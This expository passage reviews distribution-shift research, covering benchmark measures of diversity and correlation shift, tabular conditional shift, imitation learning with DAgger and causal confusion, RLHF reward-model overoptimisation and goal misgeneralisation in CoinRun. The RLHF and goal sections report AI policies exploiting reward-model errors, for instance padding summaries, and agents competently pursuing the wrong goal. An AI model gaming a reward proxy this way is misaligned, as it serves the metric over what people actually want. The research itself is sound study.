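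With a fixed labelling rule, diversity shift is a special case of covariate shift in which some inputs are new, although *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls it a generalisation. Other cases of covariate shift count as neither kind. In the example with y = x², only the frequencies of the inputs 0, 1 and 2 change. No input is new and the relation to the label stays the same, so both measures are zero, even though the straight line's error more than doubles. The benchmark therefore leaves out the type of covariate shift for which importance weighting is best justified.

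#### Estimating the two shifts

In real photographs nobody has a list of the non-causal features. Ye and colleagues therefore estimate the two measures from features that a network learns:

1. They train a network to tell which distribution an example came from, using eight features that it extracts from the image, together with the label. The label matters because colour alone may be equally common in both distributions.
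2. They estimate the density of the extracted features in each distribution, overall and within each class.
3. They draw 10,000 points from the combined feature distribution. Points with almost no density in one distribution count towards diversity shift. Points with enough density in both count towards correlation shift, with Bayes' rule supplying p(y|z).

| Dataset | Estimated diversity shift | Estimated correlation shift |
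| --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Office-Home (objects in four visual styles) | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images from five hospitals) | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles in different surroundings) | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| ImageNet-V2, compared with ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The estimates worked fairly well in a controlled experiment. Ye and colleagues used a correlation setting for colour and label of 0.1 in training and 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.1 in testing. If these settings are the probabilities that colour and label agree, the definition gives shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34, 0.18 and 0.00.

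The estimates are less convincing on photographs. The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum and has an error of ±0.80. One run on PACS with a different network gave a diversity shift of 2.68. For NICO, Ye and colleagues chose the photographs so that animals and vehicles appear in their usual surroundings about 96% of the time in training and 10% in the test. If z is the surroundings, the definition gives a correlation shift of about 0.86, more than three times their estimate.

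One possible reason is that a network can tell the distributions apart by whether the object matches its surroundings. Matches are common in the training data and rare in the test data, but in both distributions half of the matching photographs show animals. A network that extracted only this feature would distinguish the distributions, but the estimated correlation shift would be zero. The estimate therefore depends on which of several equally useful features the network learns.

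ImageNet-V2 is a newer set of test photographs that looks almost the same as ImageNet. Its estimated correlation shift of 0.49 is close to that of Coloured MNIST, which Ye and colleagues suggest may help explain why networks do worse on ImageNet-V2. But ImageNet-V2 has only ten images per class, so noise in the estimates of p(y|z) could account for some of the apparent shift.

### Sixteen algorithms on seven datasets

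Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with 15 other algorithms. None of them trains on target inputs, so importance weighting is not included. The networks were 18-layer ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, except for a small two-layer network on Coloured MNIST and a ResNet without pretraining on NICO. The table shows test accuracy for some of the algorithms. The first column of results is the average over PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17.

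| Method | Four diversity-shift datasets | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 70.5% | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% |
| V-REx | 70.0% | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% |
| Group DRO | 68.9% | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% |
| MMD | 69.7% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% |
| RSC | 71.1% | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% |

MMD makes the distribution of learned features similar across environments. Representation self-challenging (RSC) suppresses the features the network currently relies on most, so that it has to learn others.

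On the diversity-shift datasets, IRM and V-REx did not improve on ERM, but they were not much worse. Group DRO's average was lower than ERM's mostly because of Terra Incognita, where Group DRO scored 36.8% and ERM scored 42.6%. Only RSC had a higher average than ERM.

Ye and colleagues summarise the results with a ranking score. An algorithm gains a point for each dataset on which its accuracy is above ERM's error bar and loses a point for each on which it is below. RSC, MMD and SagNet outscored ERM under diversity shift, while V-REx and group DRO outscored it under correlation shift. No method outscored ERM under both, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the best method may depend on the shift.

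The evidence for this conclusion is thin. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so an algorithm with 81.6% accuracy earned a point toward its score for beating ERM's 81.5%, even though its own standard error was 0.6 percentage points. MMD ties for the top score under diversity shift, but its average accuracy is lower than ERM's. Under correlation shift, V-REx and group DRO outscore ERM only because of Coloured MNIST. Without that dataset, no algorithm scores higher than ERM.

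*The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) used the pattern as a reason to combine worst-case training over features, as in RSC, with worst-case training over examples, as in group DRO. In Ye and colleagues' results, however, RSC's average advantage under diversity shift is 0.6 points. Group DRO has an advantage on Coloured MNIST, but its accuracy there is still 32.5%, far below the 75% possible from shape alone.

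#### Why Coloured MNIST is different

A single number does not capture the differences among the three correlation-shift datasets. In CelebA, the task is again to recognise blond hair. Hair colour and gender follow the usual pattern in 96% of photographs in one training environment and 92% in the other, but in only half of the test photographs. Because the correlation disappears without reversing, a network that relied on gender alone would be right half the time, while the colour rule in Coloured MNIST would be right only 10% of the time.

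In NICO the correlation reverses, and a network that used only the surroundings would also score 10%. ERM scores 72.1%, so its network relied heavily on the object itself, which leaves less for a method against spurious features to correct.

The training environments in CelebA and NICO are also more alike than those in Coloured MNIST. The correlation differs between environments by about four percentage points in CelebA and two in NICO, compared with ten in Coloured MNIST. Spurious features are harder to identify when environments are similar, so IRM may have had too little information to detect them in the photographs, which would be consistent with its success on coloured digits.

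The choice of settings also favoured these methods more than it would in practice. To choose them, Ye and colleagues used labelled test-environment data for Coloured MNIST and CelebA, and a separate environment for NICO in which surroundings and class are uncorrelated. Someone who has such data could also train on it, for instance by refitting the last layer.

They also compared four algorithms on ImageNet-V2, which doesn't require dividing the training data into environments. ERM scored 32.4%. The three alternatives, all of which had matched or exceeded ERM's ranking score under diversity shift, scored between 28.3% and 31.9%, with RSC lowest. This supports the view that a method can work well on new kinds of images but poorly under other shifts, though the evidence comes from one dataset and the estimate of its shift is uncertain.

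### Rare values and unseen values

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, controlled the shift more closely. They described each image by two attributes, one of which is the label. Every combination of the two is equally common in the test data, while the training data have one of three problems. For images of coloured shapes, with shape as the label, these are:

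- *Spurious correlation*: most hearts are red and most squares are blue, for example.
- *Low-data drift*: only a handful of shapes of any kind are red.
- *Unseen data shift*: no shape is red, though several other colours occur.

In all three cases, images with a given combination of attributes look the same in training and test. If an image reveals both attributes, p(y|x) is stable, so all three are forms of covariate shift. Of the three, low-data drift is the one Ye and colleagues' measures can miss, because red already appears in training and need not be related to shape.

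Wiles and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on four datasets of simple or posed objects, plus tissue images and wildlife photographs. The best method depended on the type of shift. CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of an image, such as turning a red heart blue, worked best for spurious correlations. The altered images supply combinations of attributes that the training data lack, but training CycleGAN requires labels for the spurious attribute. Pretraining on ImageNet worked best for low-data drift, while pretraining and standard augmentation did best overall for unseen values.

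IRM and other methods designed for new environments brought limited improvements, mostly with rare or unseen values, and were seldom much better than augmentation. The most successful was DANN, which trains a representation from which a second network cannot identify the environment. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, however, DANN did worse than ERM on all three correlation-shift datasets.

No method was best on every dataset, even for one kind of shift. Random colour changes were essential on two of the object datasets but harmful on tissue images, where the colour of the stain may be informative. Pretraining did not always help on tissue and wildlife images. Results also depended on which attribute was the label. On one dataset, every method generalised perfectly to unseen shapes when the task was to recognise colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to recognise shape.

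The results of Wiles and colleagues are compatible with DomainBed's, even though only Wiles and colleagues present theirs as progress over ERM. Their gains came largely from pretraining and augmentation, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already included both in DomainBed's version of ERM. Under low-data drift, a model lacks information about kinds of images that are scarce in the source. Pretraining adds this information, unlike a penalty on differences between environments.

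### Conditional shift in tabular data

A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, but a table of personal data often leaves out important causes of the outcome. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, therefore expected p(y|x) to change more often in tables than in images. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses natural shifts between places and years in American census data and in records of accidents and taxi journeys.

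The study covered 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points, and split each fall into parts due to changes in p(x) and in p(y|x). In 87.2% of the pairs, the change in p(y|x) caused more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives the share as 80%.) The study counted only shifts that did substantial damage, so this result does not mean that covariate shift is rare in tabular data.

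Earlier tabular benchmarks often compared demographic groups, for example by training on white men and testing on non-white women. Liu and colleagues found that on five such benchmarks, a model trained on the largest group was almost as accurate on the smallest group as one trained on that group. The relation between inputs and label was therefore similar across groups, so a method could do well on these benchmarks without handling much conditional shift.

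They then ran 22 methods, each with 200 settings, on seven selected shifts. The last column of the table shows how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy across all these models, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation.

| Task and shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to p(y\|x) | R² between source and target accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
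| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Previous work, mostly on images, had found that target accuracy tends to rise almost linearly with source accuracy across models. In WhyShift, this held reasonably well only in the two cases where a shift in p(x) caused most of the fall in accuracy, one of which Liu and colleagues created by changing the proportions of people under and over 25. Choosing the model with the best source accuracy is thus a sensible default when covariate shift dominates, but it can be a poor guide under strong conditional shift. The share of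 the fall due to p(y|x) does not determine the strength of the relation, which was weaker for accidents than for taxi journeys even though conditional shift accounted for less of the fall for accidents.

Versions of DRO were competitive on three of the seven shifts and worse on the others, and their results varied greatly with their settings. Liu and colleagues built the methods that rebalance groups or classes on XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, and these methods did no better than XGBoost alone. Tree ensembles had good target accuracy on six of the shifts, but their accuracy fell from source to target by as much as other models' did, so their advantage probably came from fitting the source better. The DRO methods used neural networks, which may be less suited to tabular data, so the comparison between them and the tree-based methods is imperfect.

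Covariate shift also lowered the accuracy of all types of method when the population became older. Changes in p(y|x) accounted for none of XGBoost's drop in that case.

#### Adding a feature

The largest improvement in the study came from adding an input. A model of income trained in California did poorly in Puerto Rico, especially for college graduates in business, management and education. Liu and colleagues suspected that the value of speaking English differed between the two places, so they added each person's English proficiency from the census database. This reduced the drop in accuracy from about ten points to two.

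The original model averaged over people with different language skills, and the mix of those skills among otherwise similar people was different in Puerto Rico. Adding language as an input turns much of that difference into a change in p(x). Whether a shift is covariate or conditional therefore depends on which inputs the designer chose. The same feature brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota, so it helped only with a shift that involved language.

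Adding inputs is the opposite of what methods against spurious features do, and Zuo and Wang acknowledge that unlabelled target inputs cannot always show which strategy is right. A small labelled sample from the target can provide the missing information. In the Puerto Rico case, Liu and colleagues found that 250 labelled examples improved accuracy more when drawn from the groups where the relation had changed most than from the whole population.

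### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Ego4OOD* (2026) presents a benchmark of videos from head-mounted cameras, with a covariate-shift score for each environment. It reports that a simple two-layer network performed about as well as current specialised methods, which extends DomainBed's finding about strong baselines to video.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested the reverse mismatch by applying methods for covariate shift to spurious features. It used Coloured MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, which has birds on land or water backgrounds. Many of the methods, including a form of DANN, make the distribution of learned features similar in source and unlabelled target data. Most generalised poorly, and some did worse than ERM. The paper's explanation is that a network can make the features similar by aligning the background or colour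 instead of the object. The paper's own method improved on ERM by 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA, but only 6.6% on Coloured MNIST. These tests deliberately used little target data, which would also have handicapped the other methods.

Single-shift benchmarks may also be too simple. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds on Wiles and colleagues' three problems to study several shifts at once. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites a natural example, FMoW, a set of satellite images in which both the mix of regions and the time period change. The paper chooses all settings by accuracy on source data, on the grounds that users rarely know which shift to expect. This is a stricter test than choosing them with test labels, as Ye and colleagues do, but it can favour shortcuts that work well on the source.

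The older rankings may not carry over to large pretrained models. Ye and colleagues chose a small ResNet partly because larger models are usually more robust, which would make differences between algorithms harder to see. Wiles and colleagues mention CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can handle many standard image datasets without training on them, but neither comparison included it. The source distribution of such a model is also harder to identify, because an image style missing from the fine-tuning data may have been common in pretraining.

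## What happens when a model's own outputs change its inputs?

A model that controls something partly determines its own target distribution. If a driving model steers slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from an angle that a careful driver would rarely see. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and similar systems, calls this policy-induced distribution shift.

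*Imitation learning* trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, from recordings of an expert. Its simplest form, *behavioural cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning with the expert's observations as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The source distribution consists of the situations the expert got into, and the target distribution of those the policy gets into. If the expert's action depends only on what the policy can also observe, the relation between input and label is the same in both distributions, so the difference between them is covariate shift.

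In a constructed example, an expert driver brakes at a red light for 50 steps, then accelerates for 50 steps after the light turns green. The policy observes the light and the previous action, and learns to repeat the previous action.

| Light | Previous action | Expert's choice | Steps when the expert drives | Steps when the copying policy drives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Brake | Brake | 50 | 50 |
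| Green | Brake | Accelerate | 1 | 50 |
| Green | Accelerate | Accelerate | 49 | 0 |

On the expert's recording, the copying policy is wrong only once in 100 steps. When it drives, it never releases the brake and is wrong 50 times. Suppose another policy relies on the light but misreads it 2% of the time. Its error on the recording is higher, at 2% instead of 1%, but it would make only about two mistakes when driving.

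The previous action is a spurious feature here. After braking, the expert brakes again 98% of the time in the recording, but would do so only half the time in the situations that the copying policy creates. Given both the light and the previous action, the expert's choice is the same in both settings. Copying the previous action therefore fails under covariate shift, as the colour rule does on the digits that Ahuja and colleagues selected.

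### How mistakes accumulate

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and a policy trained by behavioural cloning disagrees with the expert with probability ε in situations the expert encounters. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that the policy's total loss is then at most T²ε more than the expert's. The policy has at most a Tε chance of departing from the expert's behaviour at some point, after which it may do badly on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T.

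With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, which rules nothing out because 100 steps can't cost more than 100. But mistakes can really grow this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + ½

or about 29 for these values. One process that fits the formula is a model that has to produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on by switching from its previous output. If it fails to switch 1% of the time, one slip puts it out of step until another slip puts it right. Someone who tested it with the correct previous output each time would find an error of only 1%.

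The bound is much lower if ε is the error in the situations that the policy itself gets into. If the policy controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest, giving the policy one more step adds cost only if it disagrees with the expert at that step. The added cost is at most u, the largest increase that one wrong action can cause when the expert takes over afterwards. Over T steps, the policy's total cost is therefore at most uTε higher than the expert's. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1 and the bound is Tε.

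*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, is Ross and colleagues' method for training on these situations:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain on everything and repeat from step 2.

In the example, running the copying policy produces 50 steps with a green light and the brake on, and the expert labels all of them "accelerate". Copying is then wrong on 51 of the 200 steps collected so far, so the policy that reads the light has the lower training error.

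*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) adds a bound for cloning when the expert's recordings cover the policy's situations reasonably well. If no situation is more than C times as common for the policy as for the expert, the policy's error in its own situations is at most Cε, which gives a bound of TCε over T steps. The table counts disagreements with the expert as the cost.

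| Training | Assumption | Bound | With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and C = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | Error of ε in the expert's situations | T²ε | 100 |
| Cloning | The same, with a density ratio of at most C | TCε | 5 |
| DAgger | Error of ε in the policy's own situations | Tε | 1 |

(Spencer and colleagues restate the T²ε theorem but, apparently by mistake, define ε as the error in the situations the policy itself encounters.) In the traffic-light example, the situation with a green light and the brake on is 50 times as common for the copying policy as for the expert, so TCε is 50, which equals the number of mistakes.

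The table uses the same ε in every row, which favors DAgger, because its policy has to imitate the expert in more varied situations and may have a higher error. DAgger's guarantee compares it with the best single policy for all the situations collected, and that policy may be poor if the model class is too simple. The number of rounds needed also grows roughly in proportion to T. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u can be close to T, and the bound is then no better than T²ε.

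DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros. Its main practical drawback is that somebody has to label situations the expert did not choose. Spencer and colleagues point out that people find it hard to give quick, accurate steering commands for a car that does not respond to them.

### The dispute over causal confusion

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) argued that such failures often arise because a policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause, which they call *causal misidentification*. In their example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained with the dashboard visible can learn to brake only when the light is on. A policy trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the road, and it drives better even though it has less information.

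"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested how access to the previous action affects policies trained to copy an expert, using MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. Some policies received the previous action as an extra input, which in the games was a symbol printed on the screen. Others used the same network and demonstrations without that input. All the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the others or never earned it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better on held-out data than the policies without that input, but earned less reward when they played.

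De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and others in the video game GTA V. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far. It averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other policy, although both figures varied widely.

#### Finding the causes by experiment

Their remedy assumes that each input feature either is or is not a cause of the expert's action. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or more than 16,000 for the 14 features in Hopper, so they train one network for all the sets. At each training step, they hide a random selection of features from the network and indicate which ones are hidden. They then let it act with different features hidden, giving promising sets more trials, and use linear regression on the total reward of each episode to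 estimate which features help. Alternatively, they ask the expert about the situations where the network's actions differ most depending on which features are hidden.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the method identified the true causes. When it learned from rewards, it nearly matched policies without the extra input after tens of episodes. When it used expert queries, it needed far fewer than DAgger, which took hundreds on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. On the Atari games, trials with rewards helped but expert queries did not.

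The method depends on having features that separate causes from other variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs using a random rotation, the reward after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165. For the games, they first had to learn a suitable representation of the screen.

They also explain why standard statistical tests on the recordings would not be enough. In MountainCar, the previous state and action determine the current state. Once these are known, no feature adds more than 0.03 bits of information about the expert's next action, so a standard test would rule out every feature as a cause.

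#### The reply

De Haan and colleagues describe the previous state and action as a confounder that links irrelevant features to the expert's action. Spencer and colleagues reply that only an unobserved confounder can distort the relation between the whole observation and the action, and that every variable in these experiments is observed. Cloning would therefore recover the expert's policy given unlimited data, full support and a model class that contains that policy. They attribute the failures to limited data or misspecification. In their account, the policy learns to rely on features that predict actions well, but its remaining errors are concentrated in certain situations, which feedback then makes common.

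The traffic-light example is consistent with them on this point. Copying does better on the recording only because the policy that reads the light misreads 2% of the lights. A policy that read every light correctly would make no mistakes on the recording, so copying would have no advantage.

But this reply concerns the distribution of the action given the whole observation, so it does not refute the claim that the policy used the wrong feature. Removing an input improved De Haan and colleagues' policies, but it would not help a model that fails only because it is too simple, like the straight line fitted to y = x². On the fully observed tasks, the shift was therefore covariate shift, as Spencer and colleagues say, and the failure still involved a shortcut.

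Spencer and colleagues also report that they got reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments with better optimisation and different networks. In their tests with 25 demonstrations, adding the previous action did no harm on MountainCar, where the average score was −105 with it and −108 without. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, adding it lowered the score from 5,349 to 4,451, but results varied so much that the drop may be due to chance. They did not include Hopper or the Atari games in these tests. The MountainCar result fits the limited-data explanation, as does de Haan and colleagues' finding that more demonstrations closed the gap on some tasks.

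### Correcting the shift without asking the expert again

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- *Easy*: the model class contains the expert's policy, so enough data and a flexible model can reduce the error to zero.
- *Goldilocks*: the model class does not contain the expert's policy, but the expert visits every situation the learner will visit, and the density ratio is at most C.
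- *Hard*: the model class does not contain the expert's policy, and the learner gets into situations that the expert never visits. Only new labels from the expert can show how to recover.

For the Goldilocks regime, they propose ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), a family of methods that use the original recordings and a simulator. The simplest version weights each recorded step by the density ratio between the learner's situations and the expert's. In the traffic-light example, the step with a green light and the brake on gets a weight of 50, and the steps with a green light and the accelerator on get zero. The copying policy's weighted error is then 50%, which is its true error on the road. But the correction relies heavily on one step, so the effective sample size is only about 4 out of 100.

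Ordinary importance weighting assumes that the target inputs are available before training. Here they depend on the policy, which in turn depends on the importance weights. ALICE therefore runs the current policy in the simulator, computes a weighted loss, adds it to the losses from earlier rounds and retrains. A version that is easier to analyse trains a separate policy for each time step, using the earlier policies to generate the situations for the next one.

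If ε is the weighted error and γ the error in the estimated ratios, the extra cost is at most Tu(ε + γ). Another version compares the next states the learner and the expert reach instead of their actions. A doubly robust version combines this comparison with weighting and has the bound T(ε + uγ), so u disappears when the ratios are exact.

These guarantees require good coverage or the ability to recover from mistakes quickly. Spencer and colleagues give an example where recovery takes k steps and ALICE's performance gap relative to the expert can still grow as T²ε, while DAgger's grows as kTε. If recovery is impossible, the gap can reach T²ε for every method.

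They did not test ALICE experimentally. They argue that the standard benchmarks leave no room for improvement, because plain cloning already came close to the expert on most of them. With 25 demonstrations, cloning scored 500 out of 500 on CartPole, matching the expert, and 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. The largest gap was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where cloning scored 3,353 and the expert scored 4,186. These results show that the benchmarks are mostly easy, but they provide no evidence that weighting would help on harder ones.

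### When the expert knows more than the policy

Spencer and colleagues concede that an unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data. Suppose a driver brakes on hearing a siren, but the recordings contain no sound. In the recordings, recent braking is evidence of a siren, so it is right to keep braking. But if the policy brakes by mistake, its braking is not evidence of a siren, so the expert would be less likely to brake, even when the image and previous action are the same as in the recordings.

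This is conditional shift. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that methods for covariate shift change where they evaluate the loss but keep the observed relation between the policy's input and the expert's action. These methods can weight some recordings more heavily, but the recordings still come from a driver who could hear the siren.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) explains why this can make a policy rely too heavily on its own past actions. The policy needs the history of actions to infer the hidden context, but cloning treats that history as if the expert had produced it, so the policy's own actions become misleading evidence about the context. Training on histories that the learner produced avoids this error. In the paper's analysis, such methods can handle hidden context if they have access to the history, whereas cloning succeeds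 only in some problem settings. DAgger has the same advantage if the expert who supplies the labels knows the context.

A related problem arises when the policy observes a noisy or indirect measurement of the context. According to *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026), a policy that predicts the expert well from such measurements can fail when the measurement process or the hidden context changes, and more data from the same source would not help.

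Who was right depends partly on what the policy can observe. Spencer and colleagues' objection holds for de Haan and colleagues' fully observed tasks, but many real recordings leave out something the expert knew. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* obscures this difference by treating causal confusion and feedback-driven covariate shift as variations of one problem. *Physical AI* recommends checking data coverage, history length, training choices and the shift in deployment before blaming supervised learning itself.

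### Reward models that lose accuracy

Language models have a similar feedback problem during *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of responses from an initial model, and a *reward model* learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model, called the policy, to write responses with high predicted reward. As the policy changes, it writes responses unlike those in the comparisons. The predicted reward keeps rising, but the quality people perceive stops improving or falls. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*.

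Training favours responses with high predicted reward, including those that the reward model overrates, so the policy tends to move towards the reward model's errors. The copying policy in the car also makes its errors more common, but only because it fails to get out of bad situations.

The errors can come from a spurious feature. Suppose people usually preferred the longer of two summaries because it contained more information. A reward model might learn to favour length itself, and the policy could then earn more reward by padding its summaries. But a reward model that relies on no spurious feature can also become inaccurate, if it is too simple to rank all responses correctly and has fitted the initial model's responses best. Both problems can occur under covariate shift, because people's preference between two given responses can stay the same in each case.

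Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse overoptimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. They retrain the reward model on the original comparisons, with importance weights that favour responses the current policy is likely to write. For a comparison of responses a and b to the same prompt, the weight is

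w = [π_now(a) π_now(b)] / [π_start(a) π_start(b)]

where π_start and π_now are the probabilities that the initial and current policies give to each response. The probability that a person prefers a to b cancels out because it does not depend on which policy wrote them. Nobody has to estimate the ratio from samples, since a language model can compute the probability of any response. Every response also has some positive probability under the initial policy, so the support condition holds, at least formally.

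Long responses make these weights extremely variable. If two responses each have 50 tokens (words or parts of words), and every token is 10% more likely under the current policy, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so it guarantees little in such a case. In their language experiments, they therefore used relative weights and raised them to the power 0.001. The exponent alone would reduce a weight of 13,800 to about 1.01.

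They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The table shows how often the final model's response beat a reference response according to a larger reward model, which stood in for human judges. The standard method was PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, for every model except the largest, which used a variant called GRPO.

| Language model and task | Standard method | Corrected method, three rounds |
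| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row is an average of several runs. In a separate test on summaries, the language model GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgments. The win rate was 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for the corrected method.

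The importance weights may explain little of this improvement. The method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. Standard training uses the initial model as the reference throughout, while the corrected method switches to the latest policy after each round. In a single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6% of the time, PPO with the new penalty but the original reward model won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain came without any change to the reward model. The flattened weights are nearly equal, but the comparison did not include a reward model retrained with equal weights.

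Ackermann and colleagues found clearer support for weighting in a small simulation with two-dimensional actions and a reward model with only four hidden units, where they used the weights without flattening them. The retrained reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and three rounds came close to the best possible reward, while standard training stalled. The theory favours weighting in this setting, where the model is too simple and the weights remain manageable.

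### Capabilities and goals

Reinforcement learning has a similar distinction between failures that involve a shortcut and failures that don't. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate two ways an agent can fail in a new environment. In a *capability generalisation failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In *goal misgeneralisation*, it competently pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause very bad outcomes.

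Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar experiment in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

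The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent may run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests the difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava, since the standard agent did not seek out the coin.

Slides by Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with a version of CoinRun in which a changed contrast corrupts what the agent sees. Changing the contrast and moving the coin both alter the inputs, but the coin still gives the reward. As with classifiers, the kind of shift does not determine the kind of failure.

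Goal misgeneralisation resembles reliance on a spurious feature. The end of the level predicts the reward in training but not in the test, much as colour predicts the label in Coloured MNIST. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests it relied on colour more than shape.

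The parallel is weaker for capability failures, which can also involve spurious features. A change in contrast might hide a texture that the agent had used as an unreliable sign of an obstacle. The car that keeps braking at a green light also relies on a spurious feature, but it does not competently pursue another goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and behaviour that is better explained by an agent pursuing some reward than by a policy without a goal. The definition of a shortcut has no such requirement.

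They also note that the distinction between capabilities and goals is hard to draw in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its understanding of how the environment works, and its goals to what it tries to achieve there. But when a classifier labels a cow as a camel, there is no separate behaviour to show whether it failed to recognise the animal or was classifying the background.

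Even in reinforcement learning, a wrong goal can be hard to distinguish from a lack of relevant experience. In one of Langosco and colleagues' games, an agent was rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It behaved as if keys were valuable in themselves, but it also had little experience from training of having more keys than it could use.

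## How can one tell which failure has occurred?

Unlabelled target inputs can reveal a change in p(x), but detecting a change in p(y|x) requires target labels or an assumption that replaces them. The kind of shift does not determine which features the model used, so identifying those features requires a separate test on the model.

### What unlabelled inputs can show

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of examples differ by more than chance would explain. For a single numerical feature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test computes the share of source examples and of target examples at or below each value, and takes the largest gap between the two shares. But testing features one at a time can miss a shift, as it would in Coloured MNIST, where only the combinations of colour and shape change in frequency.

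A source-versus-target classifier can find such changes because it uses the whole input. If p(x) has not changed, no classifier can systematically beat chance on held-out examples. In the y = x² example, the best classifier is correct 67.5% of the time, given equal numbers from each distribution. On 200 held-out inputs, that is about 135 correct answers, whereas chance alone would rarely give more than 115.

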